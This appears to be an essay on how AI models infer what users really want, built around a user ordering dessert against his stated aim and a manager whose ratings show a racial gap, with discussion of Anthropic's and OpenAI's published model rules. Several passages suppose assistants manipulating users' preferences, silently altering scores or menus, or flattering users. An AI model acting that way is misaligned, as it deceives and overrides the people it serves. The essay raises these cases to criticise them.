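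Designers choose which point in time a system takes a person's preferences from, even if they never think about it. Kanwal and Tran report an analysis by Carroll and colleagues in which systems that imitate people favor the preferences people showed at the start, recommenders favor their preferences at the moment, and chatbots trained on people's ratings favor their views after the interaction.

A system can also meet the condition by changing θ_T. If the assistant spends the evening persuading Tom that resolutions are silly, he wakes up with no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They cap, both at each step and in total, the difference between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's policy and those she would have under some baseline. But if the baseline is no intervention, the cap also protects the preferences she already has, which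 they concede is not good enough where those preferences involve discrimination or addiction.

Two of their other conditions are easier to apply. A system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. If Maya believes her ratings are even, showing her the figures corrects an error without assuming anything about her values. When an assistant can't tell which Tom to listen to, asking him keeps more options open than guessing.

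### Aims from words, obstacles from conduct

Under the fourth policy, the assistant relies on what Tom says to learn what he is trying to do, and on his receipts to work out how to help him do it. The receipts show that he orders at about nine, mostly on days when he bought no lunch, so the assistant can suggest something to eat at seven. It doesn't have to decide whether the receipts reveal what he values.

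The fourth policy works badly when someone's conduct is better than his avowals. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to return Jim to his owner. An assistant following the policy would accept returning Jim as Huck's aim, treat his sympathy as an obstacle and help him overcome it. It would also help Rolf, the manager who asks for white applicants to be favored but rates everyone fairly, to start discriminating as he says he wants to.

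Two amendments would deal with this. First, when a user persistently acts against the aim, the assistant should sometimes ask whether the aim still stands, and not only how to reach it. Second, the aim has to respect limits that protect other people, which rule out helping Huck return Jim or Rolf discriminate, whatever either of them really values. With both amendments the fourth policy seems the best of the four, but much of the reason is the second amendment, which has nothing to do with finding out what the user values.

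### What developers prescribe

Two leading developers have published rules on this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then fix it the user's way. Claude should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest. It should look for the most plausible reading of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

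Under the constitution, people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for code needn't learn to write it. Askell and colleagues add that this changes if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills. Her avowal then changes what counts as helping her, much as the fourth policy recommends.

OpenAI issued a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version names five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes attention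 to the circumstances of everyone affected.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage most relevant to Tom. In it, OpenAI warns that when a model privately decides what someone "really" wants, it replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, consequences he has overlooked, or a chance to think. If he might later regret sending an angry email, for instance, the model can say so. But it must not treat its prediction of what he would decide as a decision he has made. OpenAI thus rejects the third policy as a rule for acting, but accepts likely regret as a reason to raise a question.

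*Our approach to the Model Spec*, an earlier explanation from OpenAI, gives part of the reason. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. An assistant that refused Tom's order for the sake of his health would similarly be pursuing his good on its own initiative, though on a small scale.

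These rules leave the hard cases fairly open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they help little with difficult cases. The angry email is also fairly easy, because a short pause does almost no harm and the question comes up once. Tom's order is harder because it comes up every night, and a useful reminder becomes nagging within a few days. The rules also don't guarantee how the products behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues say much the same about Claude.

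### Advice that shares a person's reasons

If an assistant should raise questions and leave the decision to the user, it matters whether people want an advisor that disagrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each a conflict between two values, such as kindness to friends and achievement at work. For each dilemma, they saw replies from three AI advisors and chose the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

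The researchers built the advisors from each person's questionnaire. In one dilemma, the user can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a presentation. The table shows the advice for a participant who ranks kindness above achievement, and the share of choices each advisor received across all eight dilemmas.

| Matches the participant's values in | Advice | Reason given | Chosen |
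|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reason only | Stay home | Lasting friendship means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants favored the advisor that reasoned from their values but reached the opposite decision. It beat the advisor that matched both their values and their decision by 8.3 percentage points, and the one that matched only their decision by 10.1. Both differences were statistically significant. The other two advisors did not differ detectably from each other.

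This is encouraging for assistants that raise objections, but the result has more than one explanation. The first two advisors recommended the same thing for different reasons, and participants liked them about equally, so shared reasons alone did not make an advisor more popular. No advisor recommended the opposite decision for the opposite reason, so the study can't show whether people would have liked such an advisor as much. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's favored decision from the questionnaire. Someone who ranks kindness first may still want to stay home and work, in which case the "opposing" advisor agreed with her. If so, the result would be a warning about the first policy, because a general statement of values would be a poor guide to what someone wants in a particular case.

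In the last part of the study, participants imagined using the same advisors for new tasks, such as screening job candidates, and could now choose none. They no longer preferred the opposing advisor. Compared with the first part, the gap between it and the fully matching advisor shifted 12.9 points in the matching advisor's favor, though no advisor was clearly ahead. Participants chose no advisor more often as its role grew, in 12 percent of cases when they would only consult it, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. For drafting, refusals rose from 16 percent among the third of participants whose values differed least in strength to 41 percent among the third whose values differed most.

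All of these choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks differed from the others, so control doesn't explain the whole rise. Still, the rise suggests that being right about someone's values doesn't give an assistant permission to act on them. Tom may enjoy hearing that one dessert a week would make his diet easier to keep, but that doesn't mean he wants the assistant to cancel the other four.

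### Maya and the applicants

Maya's ratings affect applicants, who never agreed to be treated unfairly. Suppose fair ratings follow a normal curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and everyone rated 7 or higher gets an interview. About 16 in every 100 applicants would qualify. If Maya rates 100 Black applicants half a point too low, only about 7 qualify, so about 9 people lose an interview. This happens whether she values fairness deeply, only thinks she does, or values the opposite. The ratings should be corrected because the applicants have a claim to equal treatment, so the assistant doesn't need to know what Maya really values.

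Say she uploads applications from 12 Black and 12 white applicants with similar records, along with her draft ratings. She repeats that race must not affect the ratings and asks for a shortlist. The company has supplied the race each applicant reported, so the assistant doesn't have to guess from names. The assistant finds that she rated the Black applicants half a point lower on average than the white applicants.

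The assistant may infer that there is a gap and that, if race caused it, the ratings violate her instruction, but not that she is biased, because the gap could be due to chance. If ratings of equally good applicants vary with a standard deviation of 1, a fair manager would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in five. With 100 applicants in each group, she would produce one about one time in 2,500.

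The assistant should mention the gap before Maya sends out the shortlist, and say how uncertain the evidence is, rather than wait for more files as a scientist would. A false alarm would mean ten minutes of rereading for her, whereas silence could lose applicants their interviews this week. The assistant could say, "Your ratings for Black applicants average half a point lower than for white applicants with similar records. With 24 files this could be chance. You asked that race not affect the ratings, so would you like to reread the pairs that differ most?" Saying "You seem to have an unconscious bias" would go beyond the evidence, and might start an argument about her character while the shortlist goes out unchanged.

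The assistant should not quietly add half a point to every Black applicant's score either. That would raise the scores of applicants she hadn't marked down, and it would hide the pattern from the one person who could correct it. Askell and colleagues give a comparable rule for programming. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

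If she responds with dismay, the assistant can remove names and schools from the files and let her rate them again. If she says she took off points for gaps in employment, the assistant can check whether she did the same to white applicants with similar gaps. If she did, her explanation holds up, although the company might still ask whether such gaps matter for the job. If she didn't, the assistant should show her the comparison.

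She could also disown the avowal: "That line was for the lawyers. Just rank them by my scores." An assistant that only followed avowals would then have no reason to object. One that followed her reflective self might tell her that deep down she wants to be fair, but it doesn't know that. More simply, the assistant can decline to build the shortlist from those scores, since they may disadvantage people because of their race, and offer to score all 24 applications against the same written criteria. Whether it should also alert her employer depends on rules the employer ought to set and tell her about beforehand.

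### Tom and the cake

Tom bears most of the consequences of his orders. His wife bears some too, since she shares the budget and would worry if he became ill. She therefore has good reason to talk to him, but that doesn't give his assistant authority over what he orders for supper.

In January Tom mentions that he is trying to eat less sugar. The assistant may infer an aim, but not what he wants done about it. It can ask once: "Should I do anything about that, such as listing desserts last or checking before I order one?" Under the new Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, models should use what they remember about a person silently or naturally where they can. That is fine for a preference for window seats, but if the assistant silently moved desserts to the bottom of Tom's menu, it would be acting on a guess that he couldn't see and so couldn't correct.

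Suppose a man who has said he wants to avoid sugar asks an assistant to order chocolate cake. If he never asked for reminders, the assistant should order it without comment. If he did ask for them, it can write "You asked me to check first. Shall I go ahead?" and order the cake if he says yes. He would learn nothing from a lecture, since he already knows that cake contains sugar.

The assistant can mention the pattern, however, because he may not know how regular it has become. Once is enough, and a good time is Sunday afternoon, when he is planning the week and isn't hungry. The assistant might write: "You ordered dessert on 22 of the last 30 evenings, usually around nine. In January you wanted to cut down. Do you want help with that, or should I leave it?" If someone else, such as his sister, might see the screen, the assistant should wait.

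If he wants help, the assistant can use his receipts to plan, as the fourth policy suggests. If he writes that he no longer cares about sugar, the assistant should delete the aim and stop mentioning it. He doesn't have to prove that he means it, even if his history suggests he will make the same resolution next January. If he only writes "not tonight, just order it", he hasn't disowned the aim, so the assistant should order the cake and keep the aim.

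The hardest version is when Tom has written, "Don't let me order dessert after eight, whatever I say at the time," and that evening he demands cake. If the assistant obeys, it ignores an instruction he wrote for exactly this moment. If it refuses without exception, it holds him to a rule he may have good reason to drop, perhaps because guests have arrived. Some people do want help that binds them, as most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment showed by limiting their own phone use.

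The assistant can avoid most of this difficulty by asking Tom, when he makes the rule, how long it should last, what the exceptions are and how he can cancel it. If he decides that a cancellation takes effect the next morning, the assistant can refuse the cake at nine because he arranged for it to do so, without guessing which of his wishes reflects his real values. If he made no such arrangement, the assistant should remind him of the rule once and place the order if he insists. He can get cake in other ways, and if he has to work around the assistant, it will soon be no help with his diet.

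### Moralizing and flattery

Whenever an assistant tries to work out what a user really wants, its own morals can influence its conclusion. People's morals influence their judgments of one another's true selves in the same way, and the developers' documents have moral leanings too. A critic in Lawfare objects that Anthropic's constitution is aggressively Western and liberal, with the autonomous individual as its basic unit of moral concern. Many users share that outlook, but an assistant that had absorbed it might predict that a woman who gives up a promotion to care for her parents would, on reflection, endorse putting herself first.

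Reversing the case, as with Maya and Rolf, can expose this. Ruth, for example, has dieted strictly for years. She says she wants to enjoy dessert without guilt, but she orders plain salad every night. An assistant that offers to help Tom cut down should offer to help Ruth order dessert, in the same tone and after about as many evenings. If it congratulates her on her salads instead, it is promoting its own idea of a good diet.

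Some moral views should affect what an assistant does, as with Maya's shortlist. The assistant should then present them as reasons about the applicants, such as "This would be unfair to them," which Maya can dispute. Saying "This isn't who you are" would disguise the same objection as knowledge of her, and the statement would be false if she really did prefer white applicants.

Deferring to avowals carries the opposite risk. An agreeable assistant could encourage the comfortable self-image that Schwitzgebel warns about. Suppose Maya mentions her commitment to fairness every week and the assistant praises her for it each time. She gets the satisfaction of being fair, though no one has looked at a file to see whether she is. The constitution's warnings against sycophancy and flattery apply here, but an assistant can follow them and still help people say what they value if it distinguishes avowals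 from reports of conduct.

If Maya asks for help with a sentence for her annual review, the assistant can write "I am committed to rating applicants without regard to race", as long as she means it. But it should question "I rate all applicants equally", because her files may show otherwise. Similarly, the assistant can help Tom tell his doctor that he wants to eat less sugar. If Tom asks it to write that he has cut down, it should first mention the 22 desserts, because the doctor may rely on what he reports.
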